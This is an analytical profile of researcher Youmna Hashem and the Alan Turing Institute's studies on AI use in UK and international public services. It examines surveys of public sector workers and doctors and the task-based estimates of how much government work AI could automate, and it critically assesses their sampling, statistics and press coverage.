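# Youmna Hashem: research on AI in public services at the Alan Turing Institute

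## Career, role at the Alan Turing Institute and co-authors

Youmna Hashem is a public policy researcher who studies how governments and public services use artificial intelligence. Since 2023 Hashem has published research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, nearly all of it with the same small group of colleagues. In some studies, they ask public sector workers whether they use AI and what they think of it. In others, they estimate how much government work AI could take on. They have also written a few conceptual papers on AI's harms and oversight.

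Most of the recent work concerns generative AI. Hashem co-wrote *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) with five others. Their survey described generative AI to respondents as systems that create text or images on a person's behalf, often from a specific prompt, and gave the example of ChatGPT drafting a reply to an email. It distinguished these systems from decision-support AI, which helps a professional reach a judgement by predicting or recommending something. One example of decision-support AI is a hospital system that helps staff triage patients arriving in the emergency room.

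A central body introduces a triage system by defining a problem, buying a product and rolling it out, whereas a worker who wants to try ChatGPT needs only an internet connection. Bright and colleagues use the term bottom-up adoption for workers taking up AI tools on their own initiative, before or without a decision by their employer. They expected this to bring some benefits. Staff who deal directly with citizens value their discretion, and earlier research had found that discretion can benefit the people they serve, so a tool that each worker fits to their own needs might do better than a system imposed by management. They also thought bottom-up adoption could become chaotic, with different people using the same tool in different ways and public bodies finding it harder to meet their equality duties.

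Nearly three years later, Hashem also co-authored *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), which describes two more drawbacks. Workers who are free to choose how to use a tool must also judge its risks alone, and managers may respond to the time saved by expecting more.

The two routes are harder to tell apart than the terms suggest. Some employers get generative AI features as part of office software they already buy, so a worker who tries Microsoft's Copilot unprompted may be using something the organisation has paid for. Esnaashari and colleagues asked separately about personal use and adoption by the organisation, and treated the gap between the answers as the sign of bottom-up adoption. This approach is reasonable, but it relies on staff knowing what their employer has formally adopted.

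The attitudes research under Hashem's name covers professionals, not the general public. It surveyed 938 workers in UK health, education, social work and emergency services, 929 UK doctors, and 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. These surveys can measure what teachers think of using ChatGPT to write school reports, for example, but not what parents think of the reports it writes.

The Turing and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, ran a separate national survey of public attitudes to AI. The two projects are easy to confuse because the Turing was involved in both. Esnaashari and colleagues cite the national survey's 2023 report, *How do people feel about AI?*, under the name Modhvadia, for its finding that the oldest respondents knew least about AI applications. The citation does not show who else worked on the survey, so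 it is unclear whether Hashem did.

### Role at the institute

Hashem's job title is known from press coverage of the doctors survey, which the institute published in October 2024, according to Digital Health's *GMC study reveals doctors' views on the use of AI in medicine* (2025). In *Nearly a Third of UK Doctors Are Already Using AI*, an article for the technology news site DIGIT, Carter introduced Hashem as an author of the report and "a researcher for the Institute's AI for Public Services team". Healthcare Management's *Majority of doctors using AI are optimistic about its benefits* has almost the same wording, presumably from the same press release. Neither article gives a grade or a start date. Searches have found no staff profile, biography or recorded talk that would show Hashem's education, earlier jobs or dates of appointment.

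Both articles also carry the same quotation, one of the few public statements from Hashem alone. Hashem found it encouraging that doctors were mostly positive about AI in medicine, but added that "better training is needed to fully realise the full potential of AI". Jonathan Bright, who headed the team, was also quoted in Carter's article and emphasised AI's potential to "revolutionise our healthcare system". This difference in emphasis is weak evidence of disagreement, because the two were co-authors and a couple of press-release sentences cannot show much about anyone's outlook.

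*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) lists Hashem's affiliation as the Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme, as does the ten-country survey of November 2026.

It is less clear whether Hashem was still at the institute in late 2026. An affiliation often records where an author did the work, and the fieldwork for that survey took place in March 2025. However, the 2026 paper lists Bright only under pattrn.ai, so the authors evidently updated at least one affiliation. Three of the others list a second organisation beside the Turing, and Hashem is the only one of the five listed solely under the Public Policy Programme. This makes it somewhat more likely that Hashem was still there, but it is far from proof.

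### The Public Policy Programme

Cosmina Dorobantu and Helen Margetts set up the programme from 2018 to work with government bodies, and Margetts directed it until June 2025. The AI for Public Services team was part of the programme, according to Terrapinn's conference biography of Saba Esnaashari, one of Hashem's closest collaborators. The biography also mentions several projects with government departments.

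Straub and colleagues worked with government on their 2024 paper about government transactions (single exchanges between a citizen or business and a government service, such as one passport application). They needed to know how heavily people used each service, but the government's public platform for such figures ran only until 2017. The team behind the platform, at the Government Digital Service, shared a dataset of historical statistics, and the researchers filled the remaining gaps by other means.

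The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, supported the doctors survey, according to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*. The council then commissioned a follow-up study that approached a sample of the survey's respondents. For this study, the research firm Community Research interviewed 17 doctors who had used AI in the previous year.

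The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* reports another commission, in which the review and the Department for Transport engaged the Turing to develop a way of identifying, prioritising and evaluating uses of generative AI inside the department. The review also identified new time use data on public sector workers as a chance to learn where AI could help them. Hashem's 2025 report uses this type of data, so the two projects are probably related, though exactly how is unclear.

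Much of the research could not have happened without this access. Public bodies with an interest in AI adoption therefore helped bring about research on what AI could do for them, which is relevant when judging large estimates. The institute and a UK research council grant funded the transactions paper, and its authors declared no competing interests.

It is unclear what has happened to the programme since June 2025. In October 2026 the institute advertised for a senior scientist in language modelling. The advert, in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, lists the institute's mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI, but not public policy. Yet a month later, four of the ten-country survey's five authors still gave the programme as an affiliation. The programme may have closed, with the authors crediting the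 place where they did the work, or it may continue outside the main mission areas.

### Co-authors

Jonathan Bright co-authored all five empirical studies on public sector work and was first author of the original survey of public sector workers. AI Watch, a European Commission service, describes Bright as head of AI for Public Services at the Turing and formerly of the Oxford Internet Institute. By 2024 Bright also headed the Turing's online safety team, according to an MIT Technology Review speaker page, which also lists an Oxford associate professorship and past editorship of the journal *Policy & Internet*.

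Saba Esnaashari, a data scientist with degrees in computer science and economics, also worked on all five. Esnaashari led the ten-country survey and the journal article on doctors, *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* (Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues, 2025). John Francis worked on all but the 2026 survey. Deborah Morgan, who was also affiliated with computer science at the University of Bath, worked with Hashem on the first survey, the transactions paper and the doctors article.

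Vincent Straub and Helen Margetts have written less with Hashem. Straub, who by 2024 also belonged to a demography centre at the University of Oxford, led the transactions paper and a 2023 conference paper that Hashem co-authored. Margetts, who worked at both the Turing and the Oxford Internet Institute, is listed last on the transactions paper. The group also published work without Hashem, including a 2023 framework for AI in government by Straub, Morgan, Bright and Margetts.

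In a note on contributions to one study, Straub and colleagues credit Straub with collecting the existing data, designing the index of how automatable each service is, running the analysis and making the figures. Bright and Francis built the model that estimates missing transaction volumes. Straub and Hashem designed a scoring guide for generative AI, which the team applied to 20 services that involve relatively little routine work. Hashem, Straub and Bright interpreted the results and drafted the text, and all eight authors helped assign tasks to services manually.

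So Hashem, who is listed second on that paper, did a real share of both the design and the writing. For her other papers, the order of names is the only guide to who did what, and it is a rough one. The first author usually led the work, but a place in the middle of the list could reflect almost any contribution. An opinion in a six-author paper belongs to all six, and the order doesn't show who held it most strongly.

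### Publications

Hashem comes first on Hashem, Bright and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Potential*, a Turing report on the public sector in Great Britain. AOC, a Catalan public body, outlines its method: the authors took the tasks that public employees carry out, as a time use survey had captured them, and compared them with what generative AI can do. The five empirical studies, in order of publication, are these:

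| Date | Work | Subject | Hashem's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 (journal version March 2025) | Bright and colleagues, *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* | Survey of UK public service workers | Fifth of six (journal version) |
| March 2024 | Straub and colleagues, *AI for bureaucratic productivity* | Estimate of automatable government transactions | Second of eight |
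| 2025 | Hashem and colleagues, *Mapping the Potential* | Time use and generative AI | First of seven |
| July 2025 | Esnaashari and colleagues, *Exploring doctors' perspectives* | Survey of UK doctors | Second of six |
| November 2026 | Esnaashari and colleagues, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* | Survey of public sector workers in ten countries | Third of five |

Doctors answered the survey between December 2023 and January 2024. The institute released the results in October 2024, and the article appeared in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in July 2025, when the data on generative AI in medicine were about 18 months old.

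An online computer science bibliography, on its page *Youmna Hashem*, adds five more titles. The three from 2023 are:

- *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, the conference paper that Straub led
- *'Team-in-the-loop' organisational oversight of high-stakes AI*
- *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, a review across disciplines

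*Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* appeared in 2024 in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Foundation models are the large, broadly trained AI models on which developers build most generative AI. The remaining paper, *MIMDE* (2024), compares synthetic with human data to test how well systems extract several insights from many documents. Unlike the others, it is closer to computer science than to public administration.

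Hashem has ten known distinct works, including the 2026 survey. The bibliography's total of at least eight papers between 2023 and 2025 counts the first survey twice, as a preprint and as a journal article, and omits the doctors article and the time use report.

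## Surveys of public sector workers and doctors

Three of these studies are surveys. The earliest, from November 2023, is now mainly useful as a record of the first year after ChatGPT's public release.

### The 2023 survey of UK public service workers

Bright and colleagues recruited their 938 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 45% were aware of generative AI use in their area of work and 22% used it themselves. Use was highest in universities (36%) and schools (about 30%), and lower in the NHS (17%), the emergency services (12%) and social care (11%). Most users said they used ChatGPT, followed by Google's Bard at 5%.

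Two of the headline results cover only the 209 people who used generative AI. Of these, 61% trusted its outputs and 32% said their workplace had clear guidance on it. The trust figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people who distrusted ChatGPT had presumably not started using it. Of all respondents, only 16% worried that AI would eventually replace their jobs, compared with 25% of those in universities.

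NHS staff also guessed that AI, if used well, could cut their time on bureaucracy from almost half the week to under 30%, saving about a day a week. This hoped-for saving was not measured, and only staff who already thought AI could reduce such work gave a percentage.

The authors acknowledged two weaknesses. People who do paid surveys online are not typical of the public sector, and the questionnaire recorded where people worked but not their jobs. A respondent from a school, for example, could have been a teacher or an IT worker.

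### The 2025 survey in ten countries

Esnaashari and colleagues used Prolific again for the larger survey in March 2025 and published the results 20 months later. This time the respondents came from the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. The questionnaire took about seven minutes and was in English in every country, including Poland and Portugal.

| Region | Respondents | Had used any AI at work | Had used generative AI | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
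| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 999 | 61% | 55% | 36% |
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 74% | 65% | 19% |
| US | 950 | 74% | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 845 | 91% | 84% | Just over 50% |

Respondents used generative AI mostly for office work. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read, review or edit documents. Working directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. Supervisors were more likely to have used generative AI than the people they supervised (77% against 62%). Uptake ranged from 88% in technology and digital services to 49% in social welfare and housing.

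Overall, 74% of the paper's respondents had used some form of AI at work. South Africans made up a quarter of the sample, and 91% of them had used AI. Without them, the overall figure falls to 69% (about 1,730 of 2,517 people), and generative AI use falls from 68% to 63%. The researchers did not weight the answers, so these pooled percentages depend on how many people they happened to recruit in each place and don't describe any actual workforce. The regional figures are more useful, although the make-up of each sample affects them too. In South Africa, 52% of the sample was under 30, compared with 12% in the UK, and younger people used AI more. The paper acknowledges that this explains part of South Africa's lead.

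The paper's text gives facial recognition as an example of "perceptive AI", but its table of definitions describes perceptive AI as software that helps run a healthcare service, for instance by predicting missed appointments. That definition closely matches the wording in the doctors survey. Either it was copied into the table by mistake, or teachers and police officers were answering questions about hospital systems. The generative AI figures are much more reliable because ChatGPT is widely known.

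A bigger worry is that Prolific's members are unusually keen on computers. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports surveys by the polling company Gallup in which 28% of US public sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in mid-2024, and 43% did in late 2025. The Prolific survey fell between those dates and found 74%. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the difference arises because the 74% includes people who had tried AI and stopped, but only 11% of the whole Prolific sample had stopped, which is too few to explain a gap of 30 points or more. A survey of over a thousand civil servants in twelve US states, which the Hoover Institution describes on an undated page, found that one in four used generative AI for work.

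The Prolific figure for the US is therefore probably far too high. The UK and EU figures may be too high as well, though there is no equally good check on them.

### Did UK use rise from 22% to 55%?

Esnaashari and colleagues report that generative AI use in the UK rose from 22% in the 2023 survey to 55% in 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things.

The 2023 survey asked respondents about their own use only if they first said they were aware of such systems in their area of work, so it could have missed anyone who thought of ChatGPT as a private habit. The question about use was in the present tense, but one of the follow-up answers was "only once or twice before", so the results included some very light users. The published 2025 figure of 55% counts both current users and people who had stopped, and the paper does not separate the two groups for generative AI in the UK. If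 lapsed users were as common there as in the pooled sample, where they were about 15% of everyone who had tried AI, the figure for current users would be about 47%.

The second survey also covered more professions, but this clearly did not cause the rise in AI use. The paper reports that 70% of UK respondents in education, 58% in healthcare, 59% in public safety and 54% in social welfare used some form of AI. Weighting these figures by the professions' shares of the 2023 sample gives about 63%, close to the published 61% and far above the equivalent 2023 figure of 33%. The comparison is approximate because the professional categories don't match exactly.

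Frequent use is a better comparison because it mostly leaves out people who tried a tool and gave up. In 2023, almost 60% of generative AI users (about 13% of the sample) used it daily or weekly. In 2025, between 60% and 75% of UK users (33% to 41% of the sample) did so. Frequent use among UK public sector workers on Prolific therefore at least doubled in 16 months. This trend is solid even if the estimates for both years were too high, as long as Prolific's membership did not shift towards AI enthusiasts between the surveys.

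### Individual use and organisational adoption

The last two columns of the table differ by 19 points in the UK and 46 in the EU, which the authors interpret as bottom-up adoption.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many users said their organisation had adopted AI, which the paper does not report. In the EU, 65% of respondents had used generative AI and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Even if all of that 19% were users, at least 46% of respondents, or seven in ten users, had used it without knowing of any adoption by their organisation. The same calculation gives a minimum of just over half of users in the US and about a third in the UK. The UK figures are therefore compatible with most users working in organisations that had adopted AI. The bottom-up account is well supported for the EU sample but not settled for the UK.

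Staff are not always sure what their employer has adopted, so Gallup added a "don't know" option to its own question in 2025. An employer can also permit generative AI without formally introducing it. The CIPD, the UK professional body for human resources, found in its undated *Can AI deliver productivity boost UK needs?* that 73% of public sector employers allowed staff to use it, a higher share than in the private sector. Much of the gap could therefore be use that managers know about and tolerate.

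The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, asked 2,108 GPs where their AI tools came from. According to a summary in DJS Research's *Just over a quarter of GPs now use AI in the workplace* (2025), 28% used AI in their clinical practice: 13% used only tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. That is close to an even split between the two sources. Asking GPs directly is simpler than comparing two percentages, and it gives better evidence of where they get their tools.

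### Productivity and expectations

About 80% of generative AI users in the ten-country survey said it made them more productive, and about 30% said it had increased what was expected of them at work. Esnaashari and colleagues worry about rising demands because of the second figure. This is a change of tone from 2023, when several of them suggested that time savings might strengthen the case for a four-day week.

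South Africans made up about 31% of all users but more than half of the 30% who reported higher expectations. More than half of South African users gave this answer, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. Most users in the UK, the EU and the US seem to have noticed no such pressure by March 2025.

The productivity figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because people who find a tool useless tend not to use it, and nobody checked the answers against output. Users' own reports can also leave out the effects of mistakes. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) reports that in a 2025 survey of UK public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs, more than 40% had encountered errors at work caused by generative AI.

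The *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) drew 343,961 responses. In the median organisation out of 102, 27% of staff said AI saved them an hour or more a week, though the share of all civil servants could differ. The figure was 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and 22% at both HM Revenue and Customs and the Department for Work and Pensions. These percentages count people who never use AI in the base, which partly explains why the median is below 80%.

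### Awareness of guidance

The UK government published its Generative AI Framework for HM Government in January 2024. Fourteen months later, 8% of the UK respondents had heard of it. Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that the problem is more a failure to get policy to workers than a lack of policy. They recommend spreading guidance through supervisors, induction and the tools themselves.

The recommendation is sensible, but the 8% is poor support for it. Only 21% of the UK sample worked in central government, and a nurse or teaching assistant has little reason to know a document with that title. In addition, 9% of the American respondents and nearly 30% of the South Africans said they knew the UK framework, so some people evidently tick the names of documents they have never seen. The authors warn that such answers may be inflated. Judging by the American figure, much of the 8% could be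 noise, and true awareness may have been even lower.

In the same survey, 65% of UK respondents said there was not enough guidance at their workplace on how to use AI. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption*, a separate poll of 345 UK public sector workers, found that about two in five were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for, and 54% had received no AI training. Google sponsored that poll and the sample is small, but its results are consistent with the survey's.

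### The survey of doctors

The survey of doctors has the best sampling of the three. Esnaashari and colleagues drew about 30,000 names at random from the UK medical register and weighted the replies by age, gender, registration status and where each doctor had qualified. Only 929 doctors replied, about 3%. The weighting could not correct for differences in interest in AI, and the researchers say that doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

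Of the doctors surveyed, 29% had used some form of AI in their practice in the previous 12 months. The two most common types were generative AI and systems that support diagnosis, each used by 16%. Radiologists were the most likely to have used AI (48%) and psychiatrists the least likely (11%). Just over half of the doctors (52%) were optimistic about AI in healthcare, including 61% of men and 43% of women.

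The two main types of AI had quite different users:

| Share of users who agreed | Diagnostic support (126 doctors) | Generative AI (113 doctors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has increased my productivity | 45% | 62% |
| It improves my clinical decisions | 62% | 19% |
| I have had sufficient training on it | 56% | 15% |
| I know how to raise concerns about it | 44% | 20% |
| I could explain its outputs to patients | 70% | 34% |

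These groups are small, but most of the differences are too large to put down to chance. Follow-up interviews held between August and October 2024, reported in the GMC's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*, suggest a reason. Doctors who used generative AI had generally sought it out and worked out how to fit it into their practice themselves, whereas employers had often introduced the diagnostic systems. An employer that buys a system has an occasion to train staff on it, but nobody organises training for a website that a doctor started using at home. This is the clearest evidence in the three surveys of the drawbacks of bottom-up adoption.

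In the finding that reached the press, nearly 70% of doctors said they had not had enough training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI, and 12% said they had. Doctors who don't use AI account for a good part of this, and they may not need training yet. Among them, 75% reported a lack of training, compared with 57% of AI users. It is more worrying that only 8% of generative AI users felt sufficiently trained, a slightly smaller share than among doctors who used no AI.

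Hashem's comment to the press was about this result. Carter quotes Hashem as saying that better training would help to realise AI's potential and "help doctors feel confident using it in their roles". Surveyed doctors who had received some training were more likely to know how to raise concerns, which supports the call for training, but this association could partly reflect the type of system they used.

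Doctors may not lack confidence, however. The 17 interviewees already felt sure that they could manage the risks and that they understood their responsibilities, even though some did not know whether software they used counted as AI. In the survey, by contrast, only 37% of AI users said they understood who was responsible if a decision involving AI turned out to be wrong. The interviewees were a small group, and nearly all were still using AI, so they may have been more confident than most. According to the GMC, those who used generative AI said they kept confidential information out of it and asked it for templates instead. The interviewees also wanted more training, on ethics and security as well as on how to use the tools.

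### More recent figures

All these data are old for a fast-moving technology. The doctors answered their survey almost three years ago, before Microsoft had fully rolled out Copilot.

The best later figures for UK doctors are from 2025. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence* reports that 25% of 1,005 GPs used generative AI in clinical practice in January 2025, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians asked its members how often they used AI in clinical practice. Its *Snapshot of UK physicians artificial intelligence in healthcare* gives 16% daily, 15% weekly, 6% monthly, 33% rarely and 30% never. The usage rate among these 571 physicians is therefore 70%, 37% or 31%, depending on whether "use" means ever, at least monthly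 or at least weekly.

Weekly use again gives the fairest comparison over time. Pulse Today reported that 56% of AI users in the doctors survey used it at least weekly. That is about 16% of all respondents. The college's figure about 18 months later was nearly twice as high, at 31%, although its members are a narrower group than doctors on the medical register.

The figures for 2026 are higher but harder to use. In the US, over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally in early 2026, double the share in 2023, according to AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). In the UK, a survey by Heidi put AI use among NHS staff at 90%, as TechRadar's *'Patients are ready for this'* reported in August. Heidi sells AI tools to clinicians, so its survey is weak evidence for such a high figure. The General Medical Council surveyed more than 4,600 doctors for its 2026 workplace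 report. GMC's *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) lists AI among the improvements that doctors mentioned most, but gives no overall rate of use.

Doctors still seem to lack training in AI. In January 2026, the RCP's *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’* reported that 79% of doctors said they needed training in clinical AI tools.

Employers may be catching up faster, so the 38-point gap between American public sector workers and their employers in March 2025 may already be out of date. By August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 49% said their organisation had integrated it, according to Gallup. Those figures include the private sector, and the questions differ from the ones asked on Prolific, so they cannot show how far the gap in public services has closed.

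## Estimates of how much government work AI could do

The surveys covered what staff already do with AI. Hashem's group has also estimated how much government work AI could do, in the 2024 transactions paper and the 2025 time use report. Both use a task-based method from labour economics, in which the researchers break work into small tasks, judge how well AI suits each one, and add up the results.

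An automatable task is one that looks technically suitable for automation. Saying that AI could support a task is a weaker claim, because a person may still do most of the work. AI saves time only if that person finishes sooner even after checking and correcting its output, and neither study timed anyone using AI.

### Counting the transactions

Straub and colleagues began with 377 online services from 57 central government organisations. There was no official list, so they used one that civil servants maintain themselves. They found transaction volumes for 118 services, largely in government data from 2017 or earlier. For the rest, they estimated volume with a statistical model based on the type of service and visits to its web page. The model accounted for about 81% of the variation in volume (R² = 0.81).

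The total came to 965 million transactions a year, of which more than 600 million were checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. These checks don't require an official to decide anything, so the researchers concentrated on 201 decision-based services. These services handle about 143 million transactions a year, or 15% of the total.

The model supplied 99 million of the 965 million transactions, and Straub and colleagues conclude that errors in it do not affect the overall results much. That is right for the total, but they do not say how much of the 143 million was modelled. If all the modelled transactions belonged to decision-based services, they would make up 69% of that figure. The true share is probably lower, because Straub and colleagues found real data for most of the busiest services.

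### The automatability index

To find out what officials do in each service, at least one of the researchers read its web page and guidance and followed the application process. They then chose matching tasks from an international list of 193. The average service had about seven tasks. Routine tasks are repetitive and follow rules that a programmer could write down, whereas non-routine tasks need things like analysis, judgement or dealing with people. The index compares the two:

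index = (routine tasks − non-routine tasks) ÷ all tasks

The index runs from −1 to 1. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which makes it the share of tasks that are routine. They illustrate it with the service "Get a passport urgently". If that service involved six routine tasks and two non-routine ones (made-up numbers), the index would be (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5, or 0.75 after rescaling.

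The researchers also use a score of 0.75 as the threshold for calling a service highly automatable. Of the 201 services, 149 reached it, and 66 consisted entirely of routine tasks. Those 149 services handle 84% of the 143 million transactions. Driving and transport scored high, while benefits, childcare and national security scored low.

These scores are much higher than those for whole jobs. Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019), in *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content…*, developed one of the indexes that the transactions paper follows. They found that at least 70% of tasks were routine in only 16% of occupations, and warned that sorting tasks into categories is prone to error.

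Processing applications is more routine than most jobs, which must explain much of the difference. But the researchers worked mainly from what applicants see of each service, such as forms and uploads, and inferred the official's side. Applicants don't see officials deciding doubtful cases. Only one of the 201 services came out with more non-routine tasks than routine ones, even though the list includes appeals against immigration decisions. This suggests that the method missed some of the judgement involved.

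The index also gives every task equal weight, because the researchers had no data on how long each one takes. Suppose a service involves seven filing tasks that take a few seconds each and one decision that takes an hour. It would score 0.875 and count as highly automatable, although the decision takes up nearly all the working time.

The researchers also did not measure how much automation had already happened. The most common tasks included storing completed documents on a computer and maintaining a computer filing system, which an online service presumably does largely by itself. The researchers acknowledge both problems. The second is probably more serious for anyone hoping to save time, because AI can't save staff time on tasks they no longer do.

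The index measures suitability for conventional software better than suitability for generative AI, which can attempt tasks that nobody could reduce to rules. The team therefore took 20 high-volume services below the threshold and scored them using a guide that Hashem and Straub had designed. They considered each service's tasks, how staff organise the work and what tools staff use. They rated 14 services as having medium potential for generative AI and one, registering landlords' exemptions from energy efficiency standards, as having high potential.

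Straub and colleagues conclude that generative AI makes the potential for automation higher than the index suggests. That is plausible, but by design, the guide does not distinguish between replacing an official's work and helping with it, so a medium score could mean only that AI would be a useful drafting tool.

### What one minute per transaction is worth

The paper's best-known figure is that saving one minute per complex transaction would free up about 1,200 person-years of work a year. The one-minute saving is an illustrative assumption. The abstract reads as if the calculation covers all 143 million transactions, but the main text applies it only to the 84% that are highly automatable, or about 120 million. Saving one minute on each of those would save 2.0 million hours a year, the work of roughly 1,200 full-time UK workers at about 1,690 hours each (36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks).

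The paper puts the number of civil servants at about 500,000, so the saving would be 0.24% of the workforce. The same arithmetic with other assumptions gives:

| Assumed saving | Hours a year | Person-years | Share of 500,000 civil servants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute on 120 million transactions | 2.0 million | 1,200 | 0.24% |
| 1 minute on all 143 million | 2.4 million | 1,400 | 0.28% |
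| 10 minutes on 120 million | 20 million | 11,800 | 2.4% |

The estimate of 1,200 person-years depends almost entirely on how many minutes AI would save per transaction. The study could not estimate that number, so the total is close to worthless as evidence of how much time AI would save. The paper's main contribution is its transaction counts, which show where even a small improvement would be repeated millions of times.

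The counts cover new applications but not the work of maintaining existing arrangements, such as almost 1.4 million continuing claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. They also exclude local government and the health service. The authors are confident that a full count would reach tens of billions of transactions, but admit they cannot demonstrate this.

They also found that services appear and disappear quickly, for example because of Covid-19 and Brexit. They advise automating procedures that many services share, so that the automation remains useful when a service closes.

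### The time use report

Unlike the transactions paper, the 2025 report had data on how long activities take. The data came from a pilot survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). According to the UK Statistics Authority, public sector workers in Great Britain used an online diary in February 2024 to record what they did over 24 hours. The ONS notes that they did so only for days on which they worked.

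The Turing did the scoring as part of the commission that also covered its project with the Department for Transport. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the institute adapted a rubric that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 for judging how exposed work is to automation. The team considered what each activity involves, the methods and tools people use for it, and what the technology can do. Each score indicated the potential for generative AI to reduce the time spent on the activity. The authority credits the scoring to the institute as a whole, so it is unclear which of the seven authors rated the activities.

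Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, adds that the 91 activities, in 20 categories, each had a score between 0 and 1. The scores reflected complexity, the need to deal with people and how much errors matter.

Hashem and colleagues found that public sector workers spend about 41% of their time on activities that generative AI could support. The figure was 49% in education and 33% in healthcare, which makes sense because teachers prepare a lot of written material, while much of healthcare consists of examining and talking to patients. The figure was 38% for frontline workers, who tend to deal with the public directly, and 46% for other staff.

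The authors advise caution with activities that involve sensitive information, high-stakes communication, or decisions that could affect someone's liberty or wellbeing, so a high score is not a recommendation to use AI.

"Support" could mean anything from correcting a letter's spelling to writing the whole letter. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), a separate index of British jobs, sets a more definite standard by counting a task as exposed only if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least 25% compared with existing tools. The index also uses commercial language models to rate the tasks, which makes it practical to score thousands of them but relies on AI systems to rate their own usefulness.

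### From supported time to saved time

The government publicised the time use report the day it came out, in *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a press release mainly about a trial of Microsoft's Copilot. The release includes two examples from the report. Teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day on lesson planning, and AI could support as much as 75% of it. Civil servants spend about 30 minutes a day on emails, and the release claims that AI "could cut this effort by over 70%".

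Both percentages are presumably exposure scores for a single activity, but the release describes one as support and the other as time saved. If the email score were a time saving, it would amount to about 21 minutes a day. The mistake is understandable because the rubric covered the potential to reduce time, but a researcher's rating of that potential does not measure actual time saved.

In the Copilot trial, more than 20,000 civil servants used generative AI tools for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a standard working day, or roughly a seventh of the 41%. The participants probably did more office work than the average public sector worker, so the gap between supported and saved time may be wider across the public sector. The savings were self-reported, like those in the surveys, so they could be too high or too low.

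Later figures are no higher. Only about a quarter of the civil servants in Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* (2026) reported saving at least an hour a week (one hour is less than 3% of a full-time week).

Controlled experiments are better evidence because they compare people with and without AI on the same work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one with four work tasks, and participants with AI scored 25% more points on average. This shows that AI improves performance on suitable tasks, but not how much of a working week those tasks take up. The diaries help estimate that.

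The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce* estimates that AI could save about a fifth of public sector workers' time. This estimate covers robotics and AI-enabled sensors as well as language models. Even so, it is about half the Turing's figure, as expected if AI saves only part of the time spent on work it supports.

The same institute cautions that not all the savings would reduce the wage bill. Many public sector professions are short of staff and rely on unpaid overtime, so an hour saved may instead let a doctor go home on time.

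In a comment on the report, Hashem said that generative AI "could meaningfully transform the way that public sector time is spent" if the government introduced it effectively and staff received training and assurance. Computer Weekly, which quoted the comment, gave Hashem's title as research associate in AI for public services. The comment includes no figure for time saved and is more cautious than the press release.

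### Objections to task-based estimates

Trade unions have worried more about what employers might do with the results than about the method. In *Turing Institute*, a 2024 Computer Weekly article on the transactions paper, Jon Richards of the public service union Unison accepted that AI might free staff for work with the public, but warned the government and employers against using it "just to save money by making yet more cuts and redundancies". The article reported that 84% of the complex transactions "could be easily automated", a stronger claim than the paper's "highly automatable".

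Straub and colleagues had already written that they did not believe AI could directly replace the staff who deliver these services. They and Unison largely agree on this, although researchers cannot control how ministers use a large estimate. The paper's figures are a poor argument for big cuts, since saving one minute per transaction would equal the work of only 0.24% of the civil service.

Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, raises a more technical objection in *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*. It argues that a job is a coherent bundle of many types of task, so nobody can predict demand for an occupation from its routine tasks alone. The mix of tasks also changes over time.

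The transactions paper partly avoids this objection because it analyses services instead of jobs. According to the paper, this makes it possible to study what AI could do in one part of service delivery without assuming that entire roles will disappear. The point about change still applies, though, because the paper also found that services come and go quickly.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which uses a nationally representative survey of workers, finds that exposure scores explain some of the variation in adoption between occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. In most occupations and tasks where workers use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it. This is a serious problem for using the 41% as a forecast, but less of a problem for using it to choose where to run a trial.

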